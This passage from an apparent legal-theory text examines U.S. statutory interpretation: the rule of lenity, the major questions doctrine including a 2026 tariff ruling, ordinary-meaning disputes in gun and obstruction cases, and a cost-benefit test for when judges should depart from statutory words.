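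All nine justices agreed to overturn her conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, noted that under the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. He found the statute ambiguous because its definition was so much broader than the ordinary idea of a chemical weapon, and because the government's reading would bring a great deal of local crime under federal law. Congress had not clearly said it wanted this, so he held that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct.

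Dove's description fits Roberts's opinion in *Bond* better than his later one in *King v. Burwell*, which she also discusses. In *King* he could point to other provisions that clashed with the disputed phrase, whereas in *Bond* the definition was fairly clear and the doubt came mainly from the consequences of applying it. A defender of Roberts could say that he was simply reading in context, since a surprising result is some evidence of a misreading. But a court that openly relies on absurdity has to show that the result is extreme, and Roberts would have struggled to do that because many reasonable people would approve of a federal prosecution for repeatedly trying to poison someone.

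Scalia thought the statute plainly covered what Bond had done. He voted to overturn her conviction because, in his view, the Constitution did not give Congress the power to punish her conduct. Manning recommends this course, but it would have placed a lasting limit on Congress's power, whereas Congress could reverse Roberts's ruling by writing a clearer statute.

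## The rule of lenity and other defaults for unclear statutes

In *Bond*, Roberts presumed that Congress does not bring local crime under federal law unless it clearly says so. Such presumptions are default rules, which determine who wins when the other tools of interpretation leave real doubt. A judge who cannot tell whether a ban on "vehicles" includes an electric scooter must still fine the rider or let him go, and a default rule lets her decide without settling what the council meant. The best-known American default is the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

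### Fair warning and the power to define crimes

English judges applied the rule of lenity first. They reasoned partly that Parliament would speak clearly if it intended a severe punishment, according to Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). American judges justified the rule on constitutional grounds. In 1820 the Supreme Court heard the case of Wiltberger, a sailor accused of manslaughter aboard an American ship on a river in China. The statute covered killings on the "high seas". *Reviving lenity* (Harawa, 2025) recounts that Chief Justice Marshall acknowledged the force of the government's argument that Congress could hardly have wanted to leave such killings unpunished. Marshall still ruled for Wiltberger, because a river is not the high seas and only the legislature may define a crime.

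On this reasoning, a judge who stretches a doubtful statute to convict someone has in effect created a new offence. Lenity also leaves it to the government to get the law clarified, since it is better able than the defendant to persuade Congress to do so. Four justices wrote in 2008 that lenity places "the weight of inertia" on the government for this reason. The dispute, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025), concerned a law against using the "proceeds" of crime for certain purposes. The four took "proceeds" to mean profits instead of total receipts, because that reading always favours the defendant.

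The other reason for lenity is fair warning. Seidenfeld objects to notice as a basis for textualism because few people read statutes, and that objection seems to apply here too. Gorsuch concedes the point about readers but says that lenity protects the promise that people "can suffer penalties only for violating standing rules announced in advance". That is a good answer, though it makes fair warning more a limit on officials than a service to readers, which brings it closer to Marshall's concern about who makes the law.

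### A stolen airplane

*McBoyle v. United States* (1931) illustrates both reasons. McBoyle transported an airplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A trial court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine under a 1919 law against moving stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law defined "motor vehicle" to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that airplanes carry passengers and freight just as the listed machines do.

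Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, reversed the conviction. He started with the everyday meaning of "vehicle", a thing that moves on land, which fit everything the statute listed. Congress had borrowed the wording from state laws that plainly dealt with road traffic. Airplanes were well known in 1919, but nobody mentioned them in the committee reports or debates.

Holmes then argued that the law should give people fair warning in "language that the common world will understand", though he admitted that a criminal was unlikely to study the statute before stealing. He therefore refused to extend the act to aircraft just because a similar policy applied to them, or because Congress would probably have used broader words if it had thought of them. Imaginative reconstruction relies on guessing what Congress would have done, and Holmes ruled out such a guess as a ground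 for punishing someone.

Holmes did not use the word "lenity", and he may not have needed a default, since he had nearly settled the case on the ordinary meaning of "vehicle". The concern for fair warning gave him a reason not to let the law's purpose outweigh that meaning. McBoyle had a weak claim to actual surprise, since everyone knows that stealing an airplane is wrong. He could complain only that nobody had told him that taking a stolen one across a state line was a federal crime.

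### How much doubt is enough

Judges disagree about how unclear a statute must be before lenity applies, as Gorsuch and Justice Kavanaugh did in separate opinions in *Wooden*. William Wooden had broken into ten storage units in one building, going through the wall from one to the next. Years later the government prosecuted him for possessing a gun. A federal statute set a fifteen-year minimum sentence for that offense if the person had three earlier convictions for certain crimes committed "on occasions different from one another". The Supreme Court relied on factors such as time, place and the similarity of the crimes to decide that the burglaries had all happened on one occasion.

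Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the method. He thought the factors could support either result, because each unit belonged to a different victim and each wall gave Wooden a chance to stop. Every lower-court judge in the case had counted separate occasions. Gorsuch wrote that lenity required a ruling for Wooden because reasonable people could differ. He would apply the rule whenever the text and the traditional tools of interpretation leave a reasonable doubt, before a judge turns to legislative history or unstated purposes.

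Some opinions require a "grievous" ambiguity before lenity applies. Gorsuch traced that phrase to *Huddleston v. United States* (1974), in which the Court found no ambiguity at all and so did not need to say how much was enough. He asked whether someone facing decades in prison would accept being told that the law was ambiguous, but not grievously so.

Kavanaugh replied that courts must exhaust every tool of interpretation before applying lenity. He argued that judges who do this almost always find a best reading, so the rule "rarely if ever comes into play". He objected that ambiguity is "in the eye of the beholder" and that applying lenity more readily would produce inconsistent results. He preferred to protect defendants by requiring proof of a guilty state of mind, and sometimes proof that they knew their conduct was unlawful. Gorsuch regarded that requirement as one form of lenity that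 could not replace the rest of the rule.

Suppose a judge is 70 percent confident that a criminal ban on vehicles covers electric scooters. She convicts the rider if she must apply the best reading, but acquits him if a reasonable doubt is enough, because a 30 percent chance that the law does not cover him is surely a reasonable doubt. Under Kavanaugh's approach, lenity matters only when the readings are almost evenly balanced, and a judge whose job is to find the best reading will seldom conclude that they are. It also matters whether she applies lenity before or after consulting legislative history. A committee report about speeding machines might raise her confidence from 55 percent to 80, but Gorsuch would not let her use that report against the rider.

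Kavanaugh is right that judges disagree about what is ambiguous, but they also disagree about which reading is best. In *Wooden*, the Supreme Court disagreed with every lower-court judge about that. And nobody has explained what makes an ambiguity "grievous", whereas criminal courts have long experience with reasonable doubt. Kavanaugh's position is stronger against a version of lenity that applies whenever a lawyer can suggest a second meaning, but Gorsuch, like Kavanaugh, would use the ordinary linguistic tools first.

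The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and Harawa reports that every federal appeals court has used both standards. Justices have often cited lenity to support a conclusion they had reached by other means, as four of them did in *Yates v. United States* (2015), so it is hard to tell how much the rule affects outcomes. Gorsuch suspects that it affects them a good deal. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024) he wrote that lenity, whatever the label, is "what's at work behind today's decision" (quoted in The New York Sun's *A Lion of Lenity*). *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation*, a law review article, describes a majority opinion by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson in a sentencing case as a turn toward his view. In January 2026 the Court applied a related default in a case about a fatal robbery, holding that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to authorise two convictions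 in such circumstances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Reject Separate Convictions in Fatal Robbery Case*.

Another dispute over unclear penalties reached the Court in October 2026. Kendrick Beaird had pleaded guilty to illegal gun possession, and federal sentencing guidelines recommended a longer sentence for a "large capacity magazine" without defining the term. The trial judge deferred to the sentencing commission's commentary, which covered Beaird's seventeen-round magazine. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026), an advocacy piece, argues that such deference reverses lenity, because an agency's view resolves the doubt against the defendant. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that the justices seemed reluctant at argument to end the deference, and that some worried thousands of prisoners would seek new sentences.

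### The tariff case

The major questions doctrine is a default that requires officials who claim a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly gave it to them. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court held that authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let an agency force a national shift away from coal. In 2023 it held that authority to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion in loans.

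The largest application so far is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other things. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and twelve states sued, and the Court held, six to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs.

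All six justices in the majority agreed on a textual argument. The act lists nine things a president may do and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word included a power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make the act partly unconstitutional. And no president had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years.

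The government's best evidence came from an earlier law with the same words. President Nixon imposed a temporary import surcharge in 1971, and in 1975 a specialised appeals court held that the law's power to "regulate" importation allowed the surcharge. Congress repeated the phrase two years later. Chief Justice Roberts answered that one carefully limited ruling did not give the phrase a settled meaning. His answer is fair, but the text still supports his reading less clearly than his opinion suggests.

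Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They pointed out that when Congress delegates power to set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits, in one case a ceiling of 15 percent for 150 days. The government argued that emergency laws should be exempt from the doctrine, as it had in the student-loan case. There it said the whole point of such a law was to let officials respond to what nobody had foreseen. Roberts rejected this exception, noting that the first emergency under the 1977 act, over American hostages in Iran, was still in force. Another answer is that although Congress could not foresee every threat, it did choose the tools for meeting them, and tariffs were as familiar in 1977 as airplanes were in 1919.

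### Four views of one doctrine

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine unnecessary because the ordinary tools of interpretation gave the same answer. Gorsuch found this hard to reconcile with her earlier dissents, in which she had given broad grants of power to agencies their full scope. She now counted as "context" the size of the power claimed, its novelty and how Congress usually delegates, which he considered the same doctrine under another name. The charge of inconsistency is serious, although she could reply that a tax is further from "regulate" than a vaccine rule is from "safe and healthful working conditions".

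Barrett accepted the doctrine but regarded it as a principle of communication. She argued that a sensible reader expects a legislature to be explicit when it gives away a major power, just as a sensible reader of the law of Bologna does not think it covers surgeons. Gorsuch doubted that common sense alone explains such scepticism towards officials. He thought this scepticism must come from Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the lawmaking power. He also argued that the principle is old. In 1786, for instance, an English court held that a company of knife makers could not seize a member's badly made forks, because Parliament had not expressly granted it that power.

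Roberts drew on both accounts, citing the separation of powers and "a practical understanding of legislative intent". In the main dissent, Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. Kagan's group and Roberts's group reached the same result on the text, so the doctrine probably did not decide the case, but it did affect how clear those six justices thought a statute must be in the next case.

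### Whether textualists can use such defaults

A textualist is supposed to apply a statute's words whatever the result. In *Yeskey*, Scalia held that a broad law covers prisons whether or not Congress thought of them. Under the major questions doctrine, however, judges are supposed to hesitate over broad words that would confer a great deal of power. In *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism* (2023), Eidelson and Stephenson argue that judges use canons like this one to stretch the text towards values they favour, and that textualists cannot consistently use them.

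Eidelson and Stephenson examine three ways textualists may defend such canons: describing them as part of the background against which Congress writes, connecting them to constitutional values, or confining them to ambiguous text. They argue that each defence either commits textualists to positions they normally reject or leaves the canons with far less scope than they now have.

Congress long legislated knowing that courts consulted committee reports, but textualists don't accept this as a reason to keep consulting them. That makes it hard for them to defend lenity and other defaults on the ground that Congress legislates with those rules in mind. The defence that defaults protect constitutional values has a similar problem, because Manning objects to the absurdity doctrine on the ground that judges should enforce the Constitution directly and not bend statutes to suit unwritten values.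 In Kavanaugh's version, lenity applies only when the arguments on each side are tied, so it would rarely decide a case.

Barrett's account offers the best reply. If reasonable readers consider who is speaking and how that speaker normally behaves, a presumption about major powers is evidence of what the words convey, which is what textualists want to know. MacPhee (2026) builds on this in *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons*, with parallel arguments for other canons. The tariff statutes are good evidence of this kind. But a presumption that rests on evidence should be only as strong as that evidence, so it cannot justify a fixed demand for clear authorisation. Barrett's position therefore ends up close to Kagan's.

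The reply works less well for lenity. A reader can use a principle of communication to find the most probable meaning, but that doesn't justify rejecting a reading that is 70 percent likely because of a 30 percent doubt. A judge needs Gorsuch's constitutional reasons to do that. Gorsuch can add that Congress has always known that courts read penal laws strictly. It is harder for him to say that Congress expected courts to apply the major questions doctrine to the 1977 act, because by his own account the Court turned away from the older principle in the later twentieth century.

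### Who bears the cost of a narrow reading

Both defaults leave things as they were before the doubtful statute. They protect the person facing punishment or official power, but the harm the law was aimed at continues until the legislature acts. After *McBoyle*, flying a stolen airplane into another state did not violate the 1919 act until Congress added aircraft in 1945, according to Now I Know's *How to Sell a Stolen Plane*. Gorsuch accepts that under lenity some cases "will fall through the gaps".

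He justifies the major questions doctrine by arguing that it is harder to fix a ruling that reads a president's powers too broadly than one that reads them too narrowly. Congress can correct a narrow reading by passing a clearer law, which the president will usually be glad to sign, but the president can veto any attempt to take back powers that a court has read too broadly. A similar argument supports lenity, because a later amendment cannot return the years that someone has spent in prison. But the argument assumes that Congress acts when it should, and Congress can take fourteen years to change one word.

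A default that protects people from government power does not necessarily prevent harm. The default in the tariff case relieved importers of a tax. In 2022 the same approach blocked a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. Blocking it protected those who objected to the vaccine but left their co-workers more exposed to infection.

Lenity also doesn't help when a statute's clear words cover too much. In Fuller's railway station, it would free the man with the pillow, who had not slept, but not the passenger who dozed off while waiting for his train. In a private lawsuit like Oncale's against his employer, a narrow reading protects one side at the expense of the other, and neither side faces punishment or a new claim of official power.

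## Whether ordinary meaning settles hard cases: Smith, Yates and after

A default such as lenity matters only when the words leave real doubt. Textualists expect such doubt to be rare if judges distinguish what people normally mean by a word from everything it can cover. Several Supreme Court cases, most about guns and one about fish, show how much this distinction can settle.

### A gun offered for cocaine

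John Angus Smith showed a MAC-10 to an undercover officer in a Florida motel room and offered to trade it for two ounces of cocaine. Smith took the officer for a pawnshop dealer. Federal law imposed an extra prison term on anyone who "uses" a firearm "during and in relation to" a drug trafficking crime. The extra term was normally five years but rose to thirty for a machine gun, and Smith's modified gun fired automatically. A jury convicted him. He appealed, arguing that the law covered only people who use a gun as a weapon.

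In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled against Smith by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, for the majority, looked up "use" and found definitions such as "to employ" and "to convert to one's service". Smith had tried to employ his gun to get cocaine. She accepted that the most familiar way to use a gun is as a weapon, but thought this did not exclude other ways. If Congress had wanted to cover only guns used as weapons, it could have said so. She added that if "use" meant only a gun's intended purpose, the law would not even cover a robber who hit his victim with one.

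Scalia dissented, joined by Justices Stevens and Souter. He wrote that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether your grandfather's silver-handled stick is on display in the hall. He thought the majority had confused how people can use a word with how they ordinarily use it. He also thought it obvious that a witness would not commit perjury by denying that he had ever "used a firearm", even if he had once sold his grandfather's rifle to a collector.

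The perjury example is persuasive because it tests the phrase on its own. O'Connor tested it with added words. She thought it "both reasonable and normal" to say that Smith used his gun by trading it for cocaine, but "by trading it" specifies the kind of use, and the statute has no such words. Scalia remarked that one could just as normally say Smith had used the gun to scratch his head. O'Connor's example of a robber who clubs someone with a gun doesn't help much either, since he is using it as a weapon, if not in the way its maker intended.

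O'Connor had a better argument from the rest of the statute. A neighbouring subsection lets the government seize firearms "intended to be used in" certain offences, many of which involve selling or transporting guns. "Used" has to include commerce there, and courts usually assume that a word keeps its meaning within a statute. This is evidence for her reading, but readers can infer from a list of commercial offences what sort of use is meant, much as they can from "by trading it". O'Connor also appealed to purpose, writing that guns make drug deals more dangerous whether they serve as payment or protection.

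### The same verb twice more

Two years later the Court considered guns that nobody had touched during the crime. Police had found Roland Bailey's loaded pistol in a bag in his locked car trunk, and Candisha Robinson's unloaded one in a locked trunk in her bedroom closet. An appeals court held that drug dealers "use" a gun if they keep it where they can reach it when needed. In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. O'Connor gave the example of a homeowner who says that he uses a gun for protection but has "never had to use it". The remark makes sense because "use" is inactive in the first half and active in the second. She chose the active sense, mainly because the statute also punished anyone who "carries" a firearm, and the inactive sense would have made that word almost redundant. On her reading, bartering with a gun or laying it on the table during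 a deal still counts as using it.

In 1998 Congress widened the statute to cover anyone who possesses a gun "in furtherance of" a drug crime, but it left the word "uses" alone. The Supreme Court decided the reverse of Smith's case in *Watson v. United States* (2007). Michael Watson had given an undercover agent 24 doses of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, for a pistol. Justice David Souter wrote that a boy who trades an apple for a granola bar has used the apple, but nobody would say he had used the granola bar. The government objected that it would be strange to punish one side of a swap and not the other. Souter accepted this result and thought Congress should amend the statute if it saw a problem, rather than courts "racking statutory language to cover a policy it fails to reach".

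All nine justices voted for Watson, and eight of them thought ordinary English was enough to decide the case. It was easier than *Smith* because the dictionary and everyday speech agreed, and no standard definition of "use" covers receiving something in payment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted for Watson because she thought *Smith* was wrong. In her view, treating the two sides of the swap differently showed the error, and she would have read "use" as Scalia had. Souter had joined Scalia's dissent in 1993, but he now followed *Smith* as a precedent that Congress had left in place for fourteen years. A person who hands over a gun in a trade therefore still "uses" it under the statute, whatever the phrase means in conversation.

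### Fish as tangible objects

A federal agent inspecting John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico found undersized red grouper and told Yates, the captain, to keep them separate until the boat returned to port. According to Justia's summary of *Yates v. United States* (2015), Yates told his crew to throw the fish overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a 2002 law against destroying, concealing or falsifying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress passed the law after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company, and set a maximum sentence of twenty years. Yates served thirty days, but he appealed and won by five votes to four.

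Justice Ginsburg wrote for herself, Roberts, Breyer and Sotomayor, a plurality but not a majority of the Court. In a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*, she conceded that "a fish is no doubt an object that is tangible". But she thought that covering every physical object would detach the law from its "financial-fraud mooring". The section's heading refers to records. The neighbouring sections of the criminal code concern corporate fraud and financial audits, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The two nouns before "tangible object" are "record" and "document", and the verbs include "falsifies" and "makes a false entry in", which do not apply to fish. She added that another section of the 2002 act covers the destruction of any "record, document, or other object" needed for an official proceeding, and would be largely redundant on the government's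 reading. She concluded that a tangible object is one used to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive, and cited lenity in support.

Justice Alito provided the fifth vote in a separate opinion, where he thought the statute's nouns, verbs and title were together just enough to decide the case for Yates. He would have limited "tangible object" to things similar to records or documents, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS limits the “tangible objects”* (2015) describes as a broader reading than the plurality's. The New York Times reported his remark that when one hears "tangible object", "a fish does not spring to mind". What springs to mind is a poor test of what a phrase covers. "Vehicle" brings a car to mind sooner than a cement mixer, but that is no reason to exempt cement mixers from a ban on vehicles in a park.

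Justice Kagan's dissent, which Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas joined, also relied on context. She noted that the wording closely follows the evidence-tampering provision of the Model Penal Code, an influential draft code, and that this provision covers any record, document "or thing". She argued that readers match each verb to the nouns it suits, so the law can cover destroying or concealing a fish even though nobody can falsify one. She also appealed to the law's purpose, writing that someone who hides a murder victim's body is "no less culpable than one who burns ...". She suspected that the other justices were really troubled by the law's harshness. She agreed that the law was "too broad and undifferentiated", but did not think that allowed the Court to rewrite it.

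Kagan's argument about the verbs is stronger than the plurality's, and a heading is weak evidence against broad words in the text beneath it. The plurality's best point is the redundancy, although Congress often writes overlapping criminal laws. Kagan's weakest point may be the comparison with the body and the diary. It shows that a sensible legislature could want a general ban on destroying evidence, but Congress could also have wanted to deal with shredded accounts first.

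### What each level of meaning yields

The table applies the three senses of "meaning" from the electric scooter example to the two cases.

| Level of meaning | *Smith*: offering a gun for cocaine | *Yates*: throwing fish overboard |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Covered. Scalia agreed that one can "use" a gun as payment. | Covered. The plurality and the dissent agreed that a fish fits the dictionary definition. |
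| Ordinary | O'Connor, Rehnquist, White, Blackmun, Kennedy and Thomas: covered. Scalia, Stevens and Souter: not covered, because the phrase means use as a weapon. | Kagan, Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas: covered. Alito: a fish is not what the phrase brings to mind. The plurality relied on context instead. |
| Contextual | O'Connor's six: covered, because "used" includes commerce in the neighbouring subsection. Scalia's three: not covered. | Ginsburg, Roberts, Breyer and Sotomayor: not covered, because a fish does not record information. Alito: not covered, because a fish is unlike a record. Kagan's four: covered, as physical evidence. |

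Ordinary meaning mattered most in *Smith*, where Scalia used it to narrow what the dictionary allowed. In *Yates* he joined the broad reading. The two votes are consistent if everyday speech narrows some phrases and leaves others alone. People often talk about using guns, and guns have a usual use. Hardly anyone outside a law office says "tangible object", and there is no usual tangible object for a listener to think of. Context also worked in opposite directions, since the majority in *Smith* used it to support a broad reading and the plurality in *Yates* used it to support a narrow one. (Researchers have since searched large text databases to see how people use phrases like these.)

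### What a sentence says and what a speaker conveys

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why these levels differ in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He distinguished what a speaker says, which depends mainly on the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker conveys by saying it. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and giving about as much information as they need, and they use that assumption to add to or narrow the conventional meaning of the words.

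Later linguists applied this to ordinary descriptions. If a man says that he has been drinking, people take him to mean alcohol, although water would also fit the dictionary definition. They reason, without noticing, that he would have said more if he had meant something less usual. Similarly, a speaker who says "He used a gun" leaves out the usual purpose because any listener will supply it. But a speaker can block the inference without contradicting himself, as in "he used the gun to pay for the cocaine". A dictionary definition has to fit both sentences, so it is broad and omits what listeners add to the bare phrase.

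On this account, O'Connor was right that the words "uses a firearm" can cover trading one, and Scalia was right that someone who says them without elaborating normally conveys something narrower. A court has to decide which of these facts matters. Textualists look for what a reasonable reader would take the words to convey, so they are committed to the second, and *Smith* looks like a mistake by their own standard.

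Such inferences are harder to draw from statutes than from conversation. A listener who is unsure can ask the speaker, and usually knows why the speaker brought up the subject. A legislature may choose general words because it wants to reach the unusual case, as Scalia assumed about the disability law in *Yeskey*. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor has also argued that legislators often speak strategically, leaving things unclear so that a bill will pass, which undermines the assumption of cooperation that listeners rely on. So readers have to make a modest use of purpose, because they can't decide whether Congress meant only the usual case without some idea of what it was trying to do.

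### Bump stocks

A new device can force courts to choose between senses of a phrase that they never had to distinguish before. The National Firearms Act of 1934, as the Supreme Court quoted it in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic rifle normally needs a separate pull of the trigger for each shot. A bump stock is an attachment that lets the rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. Recoil drives the gun back after each shot, and the push brings it forward so that the trigger hits the finger again, hundreds of times a minute. The federal firearms agency had treated many bump stocks as lawful, but it classed them as machine guns after a gunman used them in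 the Las Vegas massacre of 2017.

The Court rejected that classification by six votes to three. The justices disagreed mainly about whether the definition concerns the mechanics of the trigger or the shooter's pull, The Trace (2024) reported. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that each shot takes a separate function of the trigger, because the trigger "must be released and reengaged" every time. Justice Sotomayor answered that the shooter pulls the trigger once and then only keeps up forward pressure. The majority also held that, because the shooter had to keep up this pressure, the gun did not fire "automatically", according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group.

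Both sides claimed ordinary meaning. *Garland v. Cargill*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, quotes Sotomayor accusing the majority of "casting aside" that meaning. But people do not talk about a "single function of the trigger" in everyday life, so most readers have no settled sense of the phrase. Sotomayor's best-known argument, quoted by the UNC School of Government, was that she calls a bird a duck if it walks, swims and quacks like one. This is a fair point about the word "machinegun", but Congress had defined that word. Roberts had used the ordinary idea of a chemical weapon to narrow a broad definition in *Bond*, whereas Sotomayor would have used the ordinary idea of a machine gun to widen a narrow one. A 1934 House report gave her firmer support. It described the definition as covering weapons that fire repeatedly "by a single pull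 of the trigger", though a textualist would give a committee's paraphrase little weight.

Alito, who joined the majority, also wrote separately that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he still thought the text was clear. He wrote that the shooting had shown a need to amend the law, but that such an event "does not itself change the law's meaning" (quoted in Dorman, 2024). Roll Call (2024) reported his view that Congress might already have acted if the agency had kept to its earlier interpretation. Holmes reasoned the same way in the stolen airplane case, where a good guess about what Congress would have wanted was not enough to extend the statute's words.

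### Gun kits

The next year the Court read a different gun law more broadly. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to run background checks and makers to mark guns with serial numbers. It defines a firearm to include any "weapon" that can fire a projectile with an explosive or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 1968 few people could make a reliable gun at home. Companies now sell kits of parts, and some sellers argued that these kits were not firearms and needed no checks or serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the firearms agency extended the act's requirements to kits that buyers can readily turn into guns.

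Manufacturers and others argued that the act could never cover a kit. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch used the example of a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Someone who had never seen the kit before built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools. He also drew on a point from linguistics about artifact nouns, the words for things people make. Speakers identify such things largely by their intended function, so they sometimes use the word before the thing is finished. A novelist may ask a friend to read her novel while it is still a draft, and people call an IKEA table a table when it is still unassembled in its box.

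The word "sometimes" leaves Gorsuch open to Scalia's objection in *Smith* that what a word can mean is not what it ordinarily means. The perjury test gives no clear answer here, because someone asked under oath whether he owned any weapons might honestly hesitate over a box of parts. Gorsuch more or less conceded this in a footnote, writing that Congress does not always use artifact nouns for incomplete objects and that clues in the statute had persuaded him it did so here.

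The act expressly counts a starter gun as a weapon, and this was the main clue and a convincing one. A starter gun normally fires blanks and has a blocked barrel, but a person without special knowledge can convert it in less than an hour. If Congress called that a weapon before anyone had converted it, it is hard to see why a kit that takes no longer to finish should be different. The challengers' best reply was that Congress had mentioned a "combination of parts" when defining bombs and silencers, but not when defining weapons. Gorsuch answered that this makes the definition of a weapon narrower than those, but does not exclude every kit. He admitted that at some point a kit is too incomplete to be called a weapon, as a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone keeps removing grains, and left the less complete kits for later cases. Thomas and Alito dissented, but according to The New Republic's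 *The Supreme Court’s Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns*, only Thomas rejected the majority's overall reasoning.

### How far context brings purpose back in

Some of the purposes that matter in these cases are those of objects, not of laws. A cane is for walking, a gun is for shooting, and a pistol kit is for making a pistol. Readers know this from everyday experience and can use it to understand a sentence without asking what Congress wanted, so a textualist can rely on it freely. An object's purpose also explains why Fuller's truck stops looking like a vehicle once it is bolted to a pedestal, whatever the park rule was for.

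The purpose of a law is more troublesome, because the enacted words can support more than one. Textualists will consider purpose if it shows in those words, and much of Ginsburg's evidence in *Yates* met that condition. But Ginsburg took the law's purpose to be preventing financial fraud, Kagan took it to be preserving evidence, and each then gave more weight to the clues that fitted. Roberts and Scalia had the same disagreement about the health insurance law, over how broadly to state what a statute is for. Restricting judges to context keeps out committee reports, but judges must still decide how broadly to state the purpose.

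Context does limit how far a court can rely on purpose. The government had a sensible policy argument in *Watson*, but the Court rejected it because no sense of "use" included receiving. This is close to Hart and Sacks's rule that a court must not give words a meaning they will not bear. In cases like these, a careful textualist and a moderate purposivist may therefore differ mainly in what evidence they consult and how soon they decide that the words don't settle the question. The Supreme Court also tends to choose cases on which lower courts have disagreed, so its docket is poor evidence of how often ordinary meaning settles a dispute easily. Even so, judges can be confident and still disagree about whether the words settle a case. In *Cargill*, Alito called the text clear, while Sotomayor wrote that "this is not a hard case" and read the text the other way.

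## Who decides best: institutional competence and the cost of errors

Alito and Sotomayor cannot both have been right about bump stocks, and judges who look for a statute's purpose make mistakes too. So even someone who thinks courts should ideally carry out that purpose has to ask how often real judges would identify it correctly. If they often got it wrong, courts might serve the purpose better by simply applying the words than by trying to pursue it.

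### Real judges instead of ideal ones

Sunstein and Vermeule (2003), in *Interpretation and Institutions*, complained that scholars usually debate interpretation too abstractly, from large claims about democracy, authority or the nature of interpretation. They thought such claims seldom rule out any reasonable method. Suppose a law bans food additives that "cause cancer", and chemists find that one additive raises the risk by one in a billion. No theory of democracy determines whether the ban applies. Sunstein and Vermeule would instead ask how well a particular institution would apply a particular method, and how the method would affect others, such as the legislators who write the next statute. A generalist judge with a crowded docket may do worse with a demanding method than with a crude one.

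Vermeule went further in his book *Judging Under Uncertainty* (2006). He recommended that judges apply clear text as written, defer to agencies when the text is unclear, and stop consulting legislative history. Siegel (2008), a critic of the book, writes that Vermeule sees no need to decide whether a legislature's words or its intentions bind the courts. For Vermeule, everything depends on a "simple but withering cost-benefit analysis". He argues that nobody knows whether methods that go beyond plain text lead to better decisions, and probably nobody will find out, but they certainly take time and money. The clergyman's case fits his argument because he thinks the Court misread the Senate's records.

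Schauer made a related case for rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy diners. The ban keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog and does nothing about a noisy child. The owner could instead tell the doorman to turn away whatever is likely to annoy the diners. That would work better if the doorman judged well, but he might let in a regular customer's bad-tempered dog. Schauer argued that it can be sensible to follow a rule even when it gives the wrong answer, because people allowed to depart from a rule when it is wrong will also depart from it when it is right. He accepted that a rule can work as a strong presumption, which gives way only to especially weighty reasons. But a rule that gives way whenever its purpose points elsewhere has no effect of its own on the decision.

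### A test for departing from the words

A little arithmetic shows when permission to correct a statute is worth giving. Say that the words misfire when they produce a result that the statute's purpose, correctly understood, would not. (A textualist who thinks that only the words are law will reject this definition, but the test is for people who accept purpose as the goal.) Five quantities matter:

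- *b*, the share of cases in which the words misfire
- *s*, the chance that a judge spots a misfire when there is one
- *f*, the chance that she sees a misfire when there is none
- *L*, the cost of applying words that misfire
- *O*, the cost of overriding words that were right

If the judge always applies the words, misfires cost *b·L* per case on average. If she departs from the words whenever she thinks they have misfired, she avoids a share *s* of that cost, which saves *b·s·L*. But she also departs by mistake in some of the cases where the words were right, and this costs *(1 − b)·f·O*. Departing from the words therefore pays when

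*b·s·L > (1 − b)·f·O*

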